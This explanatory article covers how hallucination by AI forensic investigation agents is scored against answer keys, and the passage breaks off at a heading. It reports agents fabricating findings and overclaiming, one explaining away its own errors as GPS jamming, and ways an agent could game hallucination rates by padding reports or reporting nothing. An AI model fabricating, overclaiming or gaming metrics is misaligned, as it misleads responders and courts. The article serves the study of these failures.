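# Measuring how often AI investigation agents hallucinate: scoring findings against known answers

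## An agent's report, an answer key and the counts between them

An AI investigation agent is a language model that uses software tools to examine evidence and writes a report of what it finds. The evidence may be a copy of a suspect's disk, the logs of a hacked server, a company's ledger, a patient's records or the error messages from a failing computer system. Sometimes the report contains things that the evidence does not, such as an address that appears in no log. This is called hallucination. To measure how often it happens, researchers give an agent a case whose facts they already know and compare its report with those facts. The main difficulty is deciding what to count, and two careful people can get quite different numbers from the same report.

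### From evidence to report

An agent works in a loop. The model starts with a written task, a list of tools and some initial data, and it writes a request to run a tool, such as a log search. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input. The model then either requests another tool or writes its report. Fumero, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSleuth*, built such agents to examine recordings of network traffic after attacks on web services. In their best design, a helper model first summarises the connections in the recording, and the main model then searches the web for known vulnerabilities that fit the summary. They allowed the agent 25 steps, but with most of the models they tried it needed three to seven.

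Other agents have to search more widely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, describe a run on a reconstructed intrusion from 2019, which they had hidden among ordinary computer activity. The agent began with an unverified lead about a web request. It looked up the sender's address and found a later request to a page called error2.aspx, then searched the machine's own records for the program that had created that file. It followed process identifiers (the numbers an operating system uses to track running programs) to two more programs, and matched an outgoing connection from one of them to an encrypted session in the network log. A certificate check at about the same time was unrelated to the attack, and the agent kept it separate. Its report listed the file, the programs and the connections, with the records that showed each.

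### Why a report is harder to mark than a quiz

Some parts of an investigation have one expected answer, so a program can check them. Fumero and colleagues could check automatically whether their agent named the right service, the right vulnerability and the right outcome of the attack. They had no such measure for the full report, so they asked 25 volunteers to rate reports on four attacks from 0 to 5. The average ratings were 4.33 for completeness, 4.23 for usefulness and 4.31 for logical coherence. These ratings are high, but the agent had solved all four cases, and a completeness rating doesn't measure how many sentences were false.

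To count the false statements in a report, a scorer first has to divide it into findings, each a separately checkable claim such as "this program ran at 14:02". This takes judgement. The *NIST Data Leakage Investigation* (2026), an agent's report on four disk images, opens like a human examiner's report, with a case number, an evidence list, a classification of the incident and a paragraph of background. A scorer must decide which of these lines are claims about the evidence. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides six reports on two phones into 612 claims. Given identical data from one of the phones, one model's report yielded 142 claims and another's 203, so comparing raw error counts would have put the longer report at a disadvantage. Trained people labelled the claims in two separate rounds, which at first agreed on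 494 of the 612, or about 81%.

Scoring can also penalize a correct finding for its wording. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025), in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, scored a model's output by how many words it shared with a reference text, and they warn that "He is 25" and "He was born in 2000" would score badly against each other despite conveying the same information. The rules for matching a finding to a known fact can therefore change the result considerably. A scorer who requires one particular log line as evidence will also mark some correct findings wrong. Among the attack actions that Wang and colleagues' full logs can establish, 70.1% need at least two records, and 63.4% have more than one sufficient set of records.

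### The basic counts

The answer key, also called the ground truth, is the list of facts known to be true of a test case. A finding that matches an item in the key is a true positive (TP). An item in the key that no finding matches is a miss, or false negative (FN). A false positive (FP) is a finding scored as wrong, and here benchmarks differ: for some, "wrong" means that the key contradicts the finding, and for others it is enough that the key doesn't list it. Three formulas turn the counts into scores:

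$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all findings reported}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all items in the answer key}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose the answer key has 20 items. An agent that reports a single true finding has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. An agent that reports 400 findings, 20 of them right, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of precision and recall is about 0.53 for both agents, while F1 is about 0.10.

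*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a model extracted 42 pieces of evidence, 40 of them correctly, and missed nothing in the answer key. Precision was 95.24%, recall 100% and F1 97.56%.

In an invented example, an intruder has broken into an office computer, and the answer key for the case has 20 items. An agent examines the disk and the logs and reports 16 findings.

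| What happened | Number | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding matches the key | 12 | "The program sync.exe ran at 14:02" | True positive |
| Fabrication | 2 | A connection to an address that appears in no log; a file that is not on the disk | False positive |
| Overclaim | 1 | The log shows a USB drive at 14:10, and the agent concludes that someone copied the payroll files to it | False positive |
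| The finding is true, but the key lacks it | 1 | A scheduled task that restarts sync.exe | False positive |
| The agent did not report an item in the key | 8 | The intruder cleared a log at 14:30 | Miss |

Precision is 12/16, or 0.75. Recall is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 is 24/36, or 0.67. These figures count every finding outside the key as wrong, including the scheduled task, even though the agent was right about it and the key's author had overlooked it.

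### The count that doesn't exist

The counts for findings do not include true negatives (TN). In medical testing, these are the healthy people whom a test correctly clears, and they are used to calculate specificity, TN/(TN + FP). True negatives can't be counted for findings because there is no limit to the false claims an agent could have made but didn't. The agent in the example rightly did not report that sync.exe ran at 14:03, or at 14:04, or that a different program did. Researchers in computer vision have the same problem with programs that draw boxes around objects in a picture. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) notes that any image has infinitely many boxes that a program should not draw, so the field relies on precision and recall. (The survey also mistakenly lists the true positive rate among the measures that need true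 negatives. The true positive rate is the same as recall, which doesn't use them.) *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) makes the same point about searching the internet and marking phrases in a text.

Counting log entries as true negatives makes specificity depend on the size of the log. If the example's logs held 1,000 entries and each of the four false positives concerned a different one, the other 996 could count as true negatives, for a specificity of 99.6%. With 100,000 entries, the same report would score 99.996%. An entry's absence from the key also doesn't show that it is harmless. *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark built from attack logs, has 11,300 entries that support no item in its key, and its documentation describes them as "not necessarily benign".

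True negatives can be counted for whole cases if people have labelled each case malicious or benign and the agent gives one verdict per case, so specificity can be calculated. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 475 malicious and 319 benign cases. The agent missed 14 of the malicious cases and raised a false alarm on 85 of the benign ones, so its recall was 97.1% and its specificity was 73.4%. The paper calls the 73.4% a "precision proxy", which a reader could easily mistake for precision. Case-level precision from the same counts is 461/546, or 84%. Neither figure covers the findings inside a report, which can reach the right verdict by relying on an invented file. The paper defines recall but not precision for those findings, so an invented finding does not lower the agent's score on that measure.

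A benign case also works as a negative control, a test case in which there is nothing to find. Its answer key is empty, so recall is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the case tests only whether the agent reports something anyway. Fumero and colleagues gave their agent ten recordings of normal web browsing. It reported no evidence of an attack in any of them, though it flagged possible password guessing in two. The researchers had typed wrong passwords on purpose, so they counted these flags as accurate.

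Das and colleagues got a far worse result from a phone that, by their rules, contained nothing to report. Three models made 48 substantive claims about it, of which 38 had no adequate support in the evidence and one contradicted it. The models had received 65 rows of technical records from the phone, with instructions to stay within the evidence, and eight of their claims were well supported. The case tests whether a model can refrain from making claims as much as whether it makes things up.

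### Where answer keys come from

How a true finding can be absent from the key depends on how people made the key. The most common method is to plant the facts. *A metrics based look at disk images* (2025) explains why: security, privacy and the law severely restrict the release of real data, so researchers build disks of their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long offered such material. In NIST's *The CFReDS Project* the builders of a disk can state, for example, exactly which file holds the social security numbers that an examiner should find. NIST's *CFReDS Data Leakage Case* has a fictional suspect named Iaman Informant, a detailed account of what the suspect did, and nearly forty pages of questions with answers. (It is the case behind the agent's report on four disk images mentioned above.)

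An answer key for planted evidence covers only what was scripted. The operating system also leaves many traces that nobody scripted, and *A metrics based look at disk images* notes that the creator's own traces, such as an IP address, can end up on the disk too. An agent that reports one of these unscripted traces is correct but may still lose a point.

Researchers can also carry out a real attack in a laboratory and record what it leaves behind. For *SecRespond* (2026), researchers attacked ten rented cloud machines and kept a snapshot of each disk. In one attack, the intruder enters through a database with no password, writes a login key onto the machine and sets it to mine cryptocurrency. The traces are genuine and the attackers know every step they took, but their list of steps needs editing to become a fair answer key, because some steps leave no trace and some important facts are conclusions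 that an examiner has to draw. Begimher and colleagues used test accounts to replay patterns from real incidents, and had security engineers remove findings that nobody could reasonably get from the logs and add those that require inference. A key made this way is also partly a matter of opinion. For the findings that went beyond the original alert, the engineers' lists overlapped by 81.3% on average (shared items divided by all items that either had listed).

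In the remaining method, experts work out what happened in a real case. Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt (2026), in *ABF-Bench*, did this for the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. They began with addresses that the FBI and Bybit had published and followed the money for 90 days through the public ledgers of Ethereum and Bitcoin, using fixed rules about which records prove that funds moved. Human reviewers audited the result. The rules ended the trail wherever the records left the next step open, so the key is incomplete by design. One simple tracing program in their tests reported 367 movements that the ledgers confirm but the key omits. Yu and colleagues accept such findings as valid, but the findings still lower the program's precision.

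Whichever method people use, who writes the answer key matters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) built a set of medical and political questions in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, and concluded that hallucination figures lack validity unless experts take part from the start.

### Ways for a finding to be wrong

Precision counts all false positives equally, but an examiner would distinguish three kinds. A fabrication is a finding with no basis in the evidence, like the address and the file in the example. Vulnerability codes are a typical case. Fumero and colleagues told their models to leave these codes out of web searches because even the larger models make them up. An overclaim cites real evidence but concludes more than it supports. The USB drive was present at 14:10, but nothing in the logs shows that anyone copied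 a file to it. A plain error is a misreading of a real record, such as giving 04:02 as the time when sync.exe ran. The example report contains no plain errors.

A program can catch the invented address by searching the logs for it, and the wrong time by comparing 04:02 with 14:02. An overclaim passes both checks because the record exists and the agent copied it correctly. The error is in the inference from the record to the conclusion. Somebody has to judge that inference, and human investigators disagree about such judgments. Das and colleagues note that files, timestamps and identifiers do not by themselves establish who did something or with what intent, which is much of what a reader wants to learn from an investigation.

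Das and colleagues labelled 163 claims unsupported, four contradicted and four overstated. The 163 probably include many of what this report calls overclaims, because Das and colleagues label a claim "unsupported" if it adds an interpretation the evidence doesn't establish, and "overstated" if it is partly right. The hallucination rate also depends on whether overstated claims count. The example report's rate is 2/16, or 12.5%, by Das and colleagues' formula, which leaves them out, and 4/16, or 25%, by the formula in *BEACON* (2025), which is one minus precision.

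People disagree about what to measure. Some would measure the rate of invention, because a dozen correct findings don't repair the damage done by a made-up address in a case file. Others prefer precision and recall, because an agent can avoid all invention by reporting next to nothing, and because they think the eight misses in the example matter as much as the two fabrications. A third group would check each finding against the evidence it cites, whether or not the key lists it. That check would accept the scheduled task and still reject the USB drive. Some would also give credit for an explicit "undetermined", because an agent that gains nothing by admitting doubt has reason to guess.

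## The case for reporting how often an agent invents findings

Of the four false positives in the example report, the connection to an address that appears in no log could do the most damage. Responders would block the address and search other machines for traffic to it. Finding none wouldn't prove the address wrong, because an intruder may have deleted the evidence or moved to another server. Responders couldn't tell from the wording either, since an agent writes an invented finding in the same tone as a true one. Unlike a missed finding, which leaves a gap in the investigation, an invented one sends it in the wrong direction. People who prioritize measuring hallucination therefore want a separate figure for the two fabrications, regardless of the value of the other 14 findings.

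Fabricated findings can do even more damage in court. Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and has worked in forensics for 27 years. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, he calls fabricated evidence potentially "career-ending and legally catastrophic", because an examiner can't answer a judge by saying that the AI reported malware. He also points out that attackers have the same problem with their own agents. In its account of a state-sponsored hacking campaign in 2025, Anthropic noted that the attackers' AI sometimes fabricated credentials or overstated the access it had gained.

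Protocol SIFT is Lee's attempt at a forensic agent that people can trust. It connects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to more than 200 programs on the SIFT Workstation, a free set of forensic tools that Lee first built in 2007. An analyst makes a request in ordinary language, such as to find hidden processes in a copy of a computer's memory, and the agent chooses the programs, runs them and explains the output. Lee's main safeguard is a rule that established forensic programs must produce the evidence. The agent may interpret their output but may not summarise raw data directly, because Lee expects it would then invent findings, such as traces of a Russian espionage group in someone's family photos. A log records each prompt, each tool and its raw output. Lee warns that "mitigation isn't elimination" and that a person still has to compare the agent's summary with the raw output.

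The subtitle of Lee's article promises "court-admissible evidence", but the SANS Institute says in its own description of Protocol SIFT that nobody has validated the system for forensic soundness and that it is not admissible in court.

### How an invented finding comes about

An agent that reports a false address has usually miscopied a real one. A forensic program may print 50,000 lines of text, and the agent has to copy the important details out of them. vinayvobbili's *find-evil* gives three examples of errors. Analysts often write a dangerous web address with brackets around the dot so that nobody clicks on it by accident, and an agent that restores the address may turn .ru into .com. It may turn a numerical address ending in 5 into one ending in 50. Or it may call PowerShell malware, although PowerShell is a standard Windows program that attackers happen to use. The first two errors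 produce addresses that appear nowhere in the evidence, so a scorer would count them as fabrications even though they differ only slightly from the real ones. The third is an overclaim. Any of these errors can lead a tired responder to isolate the wrong machine or block the wrong address.

An agent can also produce a convincing defence of its own mistake. For a 2026 forensics challenge, one entrant gave Claude four files from a drone that held more than 80 relevant ones. Claude worked out the file format and wrote a program to read it, but the program was faulty. As Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners* (2026) recounts, it placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz, where the drone had never flown, and Claude explained other errors in the data as GPS jamming. A reader who knew nothing else about the flight would have had a location and a plausible reason to ignore anything odd about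 it. (When the organiser loaded the full set of files, Claude got the location right.)

The claim about the drone's location is hard to classify. It looks like a misreading because the files were real, but it also fits the definition of a fabrication because nothing in them put the drone there. Someone who reports only fabrications has to decide how to classify such cases before counting.

In another entry to the same challenge, Google's Gemini took "DC" to mean a domain controller, a server that manages a network's accounts, when the term referred to the recycle bin in Windows XP. The entrant noticed this mistake, but the judges had 12 complete submissions and, according to Cyber Triage, could not tell how many of the others contained hallucinations that the entrant had missed. A rate based only on the hallucinations users notice would therefore be too low by an unknown amount.

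### Is invention the more common failure?

The documentation of *witness*, a program by the same developer that checks an agent's findings against stored tool output, opens by claiming that forensic agents "do not usually fail by missing evil" but by inventing it. It gives no count of either failure, and the agent in the developer's earlier trial initially missed a major finding. The agent examined a computer that SANS supplies as an example of a hacked machine, and at first concluded that no outside server was controlling it. The list of network connections showed only internal addresses because the traffic left through an internal relay. The agent changed its conclusion after a separate program extracted an outside domain from the text of a command.

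The example report also has more misses than fabrications, eight against two. But if acting on one false address does as much harm as several misses, even a low rate of invention matters, and a responder needs to know that rate. The weakness in this argument is that nobody in these accounts estimates the relative harms. They surely vary with the case, since missing the program that lets an intruder back in could do more harm than spending an afternoon looking for an address that doesn't exist.

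### The Find Evil! competition

At the RSA security conference in 2026, Lee gave an agent built on the SIFT Workstation the instruction "find evil", and it analysed a computer's C drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. By SANS's account, the audience believed that the agent could run the tools but doubted that a responder could act on its report. SANS then organised a competition on that question, which opened on 15 April. In the announcement, the SANS Institute (2026) admitted that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than the team would like" and listed hallucination management among the judging criteria.

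SANS Institute's *Find Evil!* was open to teams of up to five people, with or without incident response experience, and required them all to extend Protocol SIFT as a common baseline. Each entry had to correct its own errors without human help and trace each finding to a particular file, log entry or other artifact. Teams also had to submit an accuracy report covering false positives, missed artifacts and hallucinated claims. People who are most concerned about invented findings would want this separate heading for hallucinated claims, because a single error figure would mix them with misreadings and gaps in the answer key.

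The *VERDICT Accuracy Report* shows what a team could put under those headings. For false positives, it describes test cases meant to provoke them, including a disk with encryption software on it, where the right answer is "indeterminate" because having the software proves nothing. For missed artifacts, it reports that the agent found only 7 of 14 expected facts (50%) in a NIST hacking case, below the team's own pass mark of 71%, and missed evidence such as browser history and records of USB devices. Under hallucinated claims, it states that the main problem was overclaiming from thin evidence rather than inventing indicators. This is useful for improving the agent, but the report doesn't give a hallucination rate, because it lists kinds of error and their fixes without saying how many claims the team checked or how many were wrong.

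By the deadline of 15 June, 4,413 people had registered and 291 teams had submitted entries, of which 123 met the requirements and became finalists. SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes three rounds of judging. In the first, 90 working incident responders ran the agents on real case data and produced 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per finalist. In the second, judges attacked the safeguards, for instance by trying to make an agent alter the computer it was examining. In the third, they ran finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw artifacts.

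SANS announced five winners on 27 August. The figures and observations in the table come from its results page and from SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026).

| Place | Agent | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mulder | A judge ran it on a test disk, and it found 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise | Recall (83%) |
| 2 | TRUDI | It checked planted clues in its briefing, found no support for them and rejected the briefing | Self-correction in one case |
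| 3 | Camel | It can trace findings to the exact script or command behind them | Traceability |
| 4 | FindEvil | 98.6% recall on 552 attacks | Recall |
| 5 | Protocol SIFT++ | Precision, recall and F1 of 1.00 on M57, a public test case, and 14 of 14 destructive actions refused | Accuracy on one case, and resistance to tampering |

Only the fifth-place result includes a figure for false findings. The judge counted 119 artifacts that Mulder found and 24 that it missed, but those counts would have been the same if Mulder had also invented 50 artifacts. Invented findings wouldn't change the recall figure for FindEvil either. Protocol SIFT++ had no false positives on M57, which is a good result, though SANS doesn't say how many findings the agent reported there.

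### What SANS's conclusion rests on

SANS said in its press release on the competition that with "fabrication effectively ruled out", judges could compare the agents on how thoroughly they investigated. The results page calls this "a solved-problem milestone for the field".

In the press release, that conclusion directly follows a passage about tampering. Almost all of the 123 finalists blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation through restrictions in their code, rather than relying on the model to follow instructions. These restrictions are valuable because an agent that changes the evidence can ruin a case, but they don't prevent an agent from reporting false findings about that evidence.

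The results page gives a better reason, which is that nearly every serious entry required a finding to trace to a real artifact, so the software would reject one that cited a nonexistent file. This check would probably have stopped both fabrications in the example report. It wouldn't have stopped the overclaim about the payroll files, which cites a genuine log entry about a USB drive. It also wouldn't stop an agent from misquoting a real record unless the software compared the quote with the record. The winning agent, *mulder*, has such a rule, and its developer describes findings with fabricated citations as "structurally impossible to submit", but also reports a median false-positive figure of 10% for its best model on the NIST data leakage case.

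SANS's own pages mention other false findings. Protocol SIFT++ marked as confirmed a claim that a computer contained a rootkit (malware that hides itself from the operating system), then withdrew the claim. Another finalist withdrew four false positives. The judges rightly rewarded these retractions, but each one began as a finding that the agent had accepted. The results page also lists five questions for buyers to ask about an agent. The first is whether it can prove a finding or only cite one confidently. The SANS Institute says all five "broke real submissions", so some of the 291 entries failed on that point, though the winners may not have.

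The third round of judging could have supplied the missing evidence. Judges can measure the rate of fabrication by tracing a few hundred findings back to the raw data and recording how many have no support there. SANS describes the tracing but doesn't say how many findings were traced or how many failed. It says that claims the judges couldn't regenerate "did not count", although those are the claims a hallucination rate is calculated from. Neither the results page nor the press release gives a rate for Protocol SIFT, so a reader can't tell how much the winners improved on it. The competition does support the narrower conclusion that the best agents now seldom cite evidence that doesn't exist.

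Individual entrants made bolder claims. *DeepSIFT* advertises "0 hallucinations" on two cases and includes a script that checks the findings from one of them against the raw tool output, with an expected result of 27 out of 27. Anyone can run the script, whereas most such claims can't be checked this way. But 27 findings is a small sample, and an agent that invents one finding in 20 would still produce 27 real ones in a row about a quarter of the time if its errors are independent ($0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$).

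Researchers often leave out the rate too. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies on AI for cyber investigations and open-source intelligence (gathering information from public sources). More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated, and it reported 4%, under conditions that the reviewers call favourable and non-reproducible. Other studies measured reasoning errors and factual corrections, but on general questions unrelated to intelligence work. The reviewers chose the studies partly by expert judgement, so another team might find a second measurement. Their count covers only open-source intelligence, so it leaves out forensic work such as Das and colleagues' study of phone reports.

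### Four rates from one report

Suppose that SANS or anyone else did publish a hallucination rate. A reader would still have to ask what it counted. The example report gives four answers:

| What counts as a hallucination | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | All findings | 2/16 = 12.5% |
| Fabrications and the overclaim | All findings | 3/16 = 18.75% |
| Every finding that matches nothing in the answer key | All findings | 4/16 = 25% |
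| Reports with at least one fabrication | All reports | 1/1 = 100% |

The first rate fits Lee's worry most closely, since it counts only findings with no supporting evidence. The second also counts the claim that someone copied the payroll files to the USB drive. That claim could harm an employee accused of the theft, even though the log entry about the drive was genuine. The third also counts the finding about the scheduled task, although the agent was right about it.

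The fourth rate suits anyone who has to rely on a report as a whole. One invented file can discredit an examiner's entire testimony, and a low rate per finding does not guarantee a clean report. If each finding has a probability $p$ of being a fabrication, and the errors are independent, the chance that a report with $n$ findings contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each finding has a 1% chance of being false and errors are independent, a report with 100 findings has a 63% chance of containing at least one false finding. Real errors may cluster, because one misread file can produce several false findings, and then fewer reports would contain any. A single report can't establish the rate across reports, so the 100% in the table means only that this report contains at least one false finding.

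BEACON uses the third definition, one minus precision. Its developers trained a language model to read accounts of online fraud and decide which of 20 labels applied, 14 for stages of the crime and 6 for kinds of psychological manipulation. They call a label a hallucination if the model applied it but the experts didn't.

*BEACON* reports that the rate by this measure fell from 36% to 14% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The model chose labels from a fixed list, so its "hallucinations" are disagreements with the experts about whether, say, a scam relied on urgency, rather than inventions such as a made-up address. Some may be gross errors and others close judgment calls.

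The reported error rate also depends on how it is averaged. The paper lists a rate for each of the 20 labels, and the plain average of those rates is 30% before fine-tuning and 12% after, instead of the 36% and 14% in its summary row. The improvement is large either way, but the 14% is not comparable with Palmieri and colleagues' 4%, because the first figure measures wrong labels on a fixed list and the second measures errors in a search of public sources.

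### How to lower the rate without improving the agent

An agent can lower its fabrication rate by adding trivial but true findings. Suppose the example agent adds 14 of them, such as that the disk has a Windows folder and that the log contains entries from the day of the attack. Its fabrication rate drops from 2/16 (12.5%) to 2/30 (6.7%), but the report still contains the same false address and nonexistent file, and it takes longer to read. Splitting a true finding into several also lowers the rate. For example, "Sync.exe ran at 14:02 from the downloads folder" can become separate findings about the program, the time and the folder.

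Padding would raise the rate under BEACON's formula instead. The answer key wouldn't list the Windows folder, so all 14 additions would count as false positives and the rate would rise from 25% (4/16) to 60% (18/30). That discourages padding, but only by counting true statements as hallucinations. A simpler protection is to publish the number of fabrications next to the rate, because padding would leave that number at two.

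An agent can also avoid fabrications by reporting little or nothing. If it reports nothing, it has no fabrications and no affected reports, and its rate per finding is undefined (0/0). If it reports only that sync.exe ran at 14:02, its rate is 0/1, even though it missed 19 of the 20 items in the answer key. In its first run on a recording of network traffic, the VERDICT team's agent reported no findings and gave the verdict "no evil". A limit on the number of packets had hidden the later part of the case, and the agent had discarded usable output because the last packet was incomplete. The *VERDICT Accuracy Report* includes this run in its section on hallucinated claims, which is reasonable because the verdict was wrong, but a rate per finding wouldn't count the error.

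A less extreme version shows up in BEACON's results, where fine-tuning changed the hallucination rate and recall in different ways from one label to the next:

| Label | Hallucination rate, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional exploitation | 73% → 0% | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Discovery (searching the victim's data) | 74% → 0% | 0.86 → 0.43 |
| Escalation (moving on to a more serious crime) | 67% → 67% | 0.89 → 0.11 |
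| Defence evasion (hiding the offender's tracks) | 0% → 14% | 0.07 → 0.80 |

For emotional exploitation, the model stopped applying the label wrongly and found as many true cases as before, which shows that the hallucination rate can fall without the model missing more true cases. For discovery, the rate improved just as much, but the model found only half as many true cases as before.

Ranking the models by hallucination rate is harder to defend for the other two labels. For every nine true cases of escalation, the original model applied the label about 24 times and was wrong 16 times, while the fine-tuned model applied it about three times and was wrong twice. Both have a hallucination rate of two-thirds, but the original model found eight of the nine cases and the fine-tuned model found one. For defence evasion, the original model has the lower hallucination rate, 0% against 14%, because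 it hardly ever used the label. The fine-tuned model found 80% of the true cases, and few investigators would choose the original model over it.

The documentation for *witness* says that "a tool that refuses everything has perfect precision", so it also reports how many true claims the program rejects. In a test with 1,083 claims about two computers, *witness* accepted all 519 that the stored evidence supported and rejected the other 564. The claims were scripted, so the result describes the checking program and doesn't show how often an agent would invent findings.

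The same documentation also discloses a miss. The program rejects the claim that a certain domain was controlling the hacked computer, although the intruder did use it. The domain appears in the exported evidence only among loose strings of text, with nothing to connect it to a program that ran, so the rejection is correct on that evidence. The program's report lists the rejection and the reason for it, so a careful responder could still follow it up, but the hallucination rate is zero whether or not they do.

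## The case for counting misses and false alarms against an answer key

The agent in the example left out eight of the 20 items in the answer key, including the fact that the intruder cleared a log at 14:30. Suppose another of the eight was a backdoor, a hidden way back into the computer. The responders would delete sync.exe and close the case, and the intruder could return the next day. People who want to score both kinds of error think this omission harms the victim at least as much as the invented address does. It is also harder to discover, because a responder who reads about a false address can search the logs for it and will have reason to doubt it when nothing turns up. A report that omits the backdoor has no sentence about it to check, and all the report's findings may be correct. Only someone who already knows about the backdoor can notice that it is missing, so this group insists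 on test cases with an answer key.

To learn whether forensic agents more often invent malicious activity or miss it, a developer has to count both errors. Checking only the findings in a report will reveal inventions but no misses, so it can't support the claim in the documentation of *witness* that agents usually fail by inventing.

### From testing tools to testing agents

Forensic laboratories already rely on this kind of test for ordinary software. NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme divides forensic work into single functions, such as recovering a deleted file or searching a disk for a word. For each function, NIST publishes requirements and test cases, then reports how particular tools perform. The reports mostly describe the results in words, which makes tools hard to compare.

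*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2026) turns five of the programme's areas into a benchmark that gives precision, recall and F1. It has 63 test cases with 10,968 variations, and it can score output from a commercial tool, a script written by a language model or an agent. String search is the easiest area to score. NIST gave a four-digit number to each line of text that a search should find, so nobody has to interpret the results. In one test, lines 0896, 0898 and 0900 contain the word "DireWolf". A tool that returns 0896, 0898 and 0911 has two true positives, one false positive and one miss.

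Other areas need a rule for how closely a finding must match the answer key, and the benchmark's rules differ a great deal. A recovered deleted file counts as a true positive only if the tool found every block of disk space the file occupied. If one block is missing, the file counts as a false positive. But a picture that a tool pieced together from raw data counts as a true positive if it opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. Wickramasekara and colleagues chose 20% because every picture they judged usable in a trial run was above it. Both rules are defensible, but the same F1 score reflects a stricter test for deleted files than for pictures.

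An answer key can also reflect errors or formatting choices in the software that produced it. NIST supplies test files from the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, but no list of their contents. So Wickramasekara and colleagues extracted the contents with regipy, a free software library, and used its output as the key. A second library, python-registry, scored about 0.95 against this key on most of the 25 tests, but 0.25 on one and 0.0036 on another. The researchers take these results as support for the key. But the scores don't show which library misread the files, or whether the two only print the same value differently.

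Most of the published experiments check the scorer by giving it answers that should get full marks, and those answers did. None of the experiments tests an agent. An agent's report also contains conclusions, such as how the intruder got in, and NIST has no line numbers for those.

### Scoring a written report

For a written report, the scorer has to do five things:

1. Split the report into findings that each make one claim. The example report has 16.
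2. Decide what makes a finding match an item in the key. A strict rule might require the exact time at which sync.exe ran, and a lenient one might accept "in the early afternoon".
3. Pair findings with items, using each finding and each item at most once.
4. Count the pairs as true positives and the leftover items as misses. Leftover findings are false positives, either all of them or only those that the key contradicts.
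5. Repeat this for every case and average the results.

The choice in step 4 can change the number of false positives. The example report has four only if every leftover finding counts. If only contradicted findings count, the true finding about the scheduled task no longer lowers the score, but the fabrications may not lower it either, because a key that lists 20 things that happened doesn't usually include the fact that a particular address never appeared in the logs. The report could then have no false positives, even though two of its findings are fabricated.

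The scorer also has to choose how to combine results across cases. Suppose the example agent also examined a small case with five items in the key and found all five. Averaging its two recall figures, 0.60 and 1, gives each case the same weight and produces 0.80. Pooling the items gives each item the same weight and produces 17 of 25, or 0.68. AutoDFBench averages within each of its five areas and then across them, so its 49 registry variations together carry as much weight as its 8,147 variations on deleted files.

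A paper's definitions of false positive and false negative are also worth checking. For one database test, Wickramasekara and colleagues describe a row that the tool omitted as a false positive and an extra row as a false negative, the reverse of the usual meaning. This leaves F1 unchanged, because its formula adds the two counts together, but it swaps the values of precision and recall.

### Why each finding should match only once

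Step 3 prevents a long, broad finding from collecting credit for half the key. Take three items from the example's key:

- A: sync.exe ran at 14:02.
- B: sync.exe was in the downloads folder.
- C: The intruder cleared a log at 14:30.

Suppose a different agent reports two findings about the three items. The first is "The intruder ran sync.exe from the downloads folder at 14:02 and cleared a log at 14:30", and the second is "sync.exe ran at 14:02". The first finding could match any of the three items, while the second could match only A.

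| Pairing rule | Pairs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A finding may match any number of items | Wordy with A, B and C | 3/3 |
| One item each, first come first served | Wordy with A; nothing left for the short finding | 1/3 |
| One item each, as many pairs as possible | Short with A; wordy with B | 2/3 |

The last rule is called maximum bipartite matching ("bipartite" because the pairs join two groups, findings and items). A program can start with any pairing and look for exchanges that add a pair. Here the wordy finding starts with A and the short finding has no partner, so the program moves the wordy finding to B and gives A to the short one. It stops when no exchange adds another pair. The number of pairs is then the largest possible, so it doesn't depend on the order in which the agent listed its findings.

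Before the VERDICT team adopted this rule, its scorer used a simpler measure, Jaccard similarity, according to the *VERDICT Accuracy Report*. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined, so it penalises long findings. If a key item has six distinctive words and a 30-word finding contains all of them, the similarity is only 6/30, or 0.2. The new scorer measures how much of the expected item the finding covers, which in this case is all of it. But a long enough finding can then cover several items, so the team limited each finding to one item.

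One-to-one matching will sometimes underrate an agent that writes dense sentences. The wordy finding above states all three facts, so a recall of 2/3 understates what the agent found. Splitting the finding into three before matching would solve the problem. One-to-one matching is best understood as protection against bad splitting.

VERDICT's recall of 7 out of 14 on NIST's hacking case comes from this scorer. All seven misses involved types of evidence that the software hadn't processed in that run, which the team could not have learned from a hallucination rate. The team should therefore write more parsers before it tries a better model.

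VERDICT's scorer outputs recall and whether the overall verdict fits the key, but not precision. VERDICT relies on other checks to catch false findings, including test cases with nothing to find.

### What counts as a match

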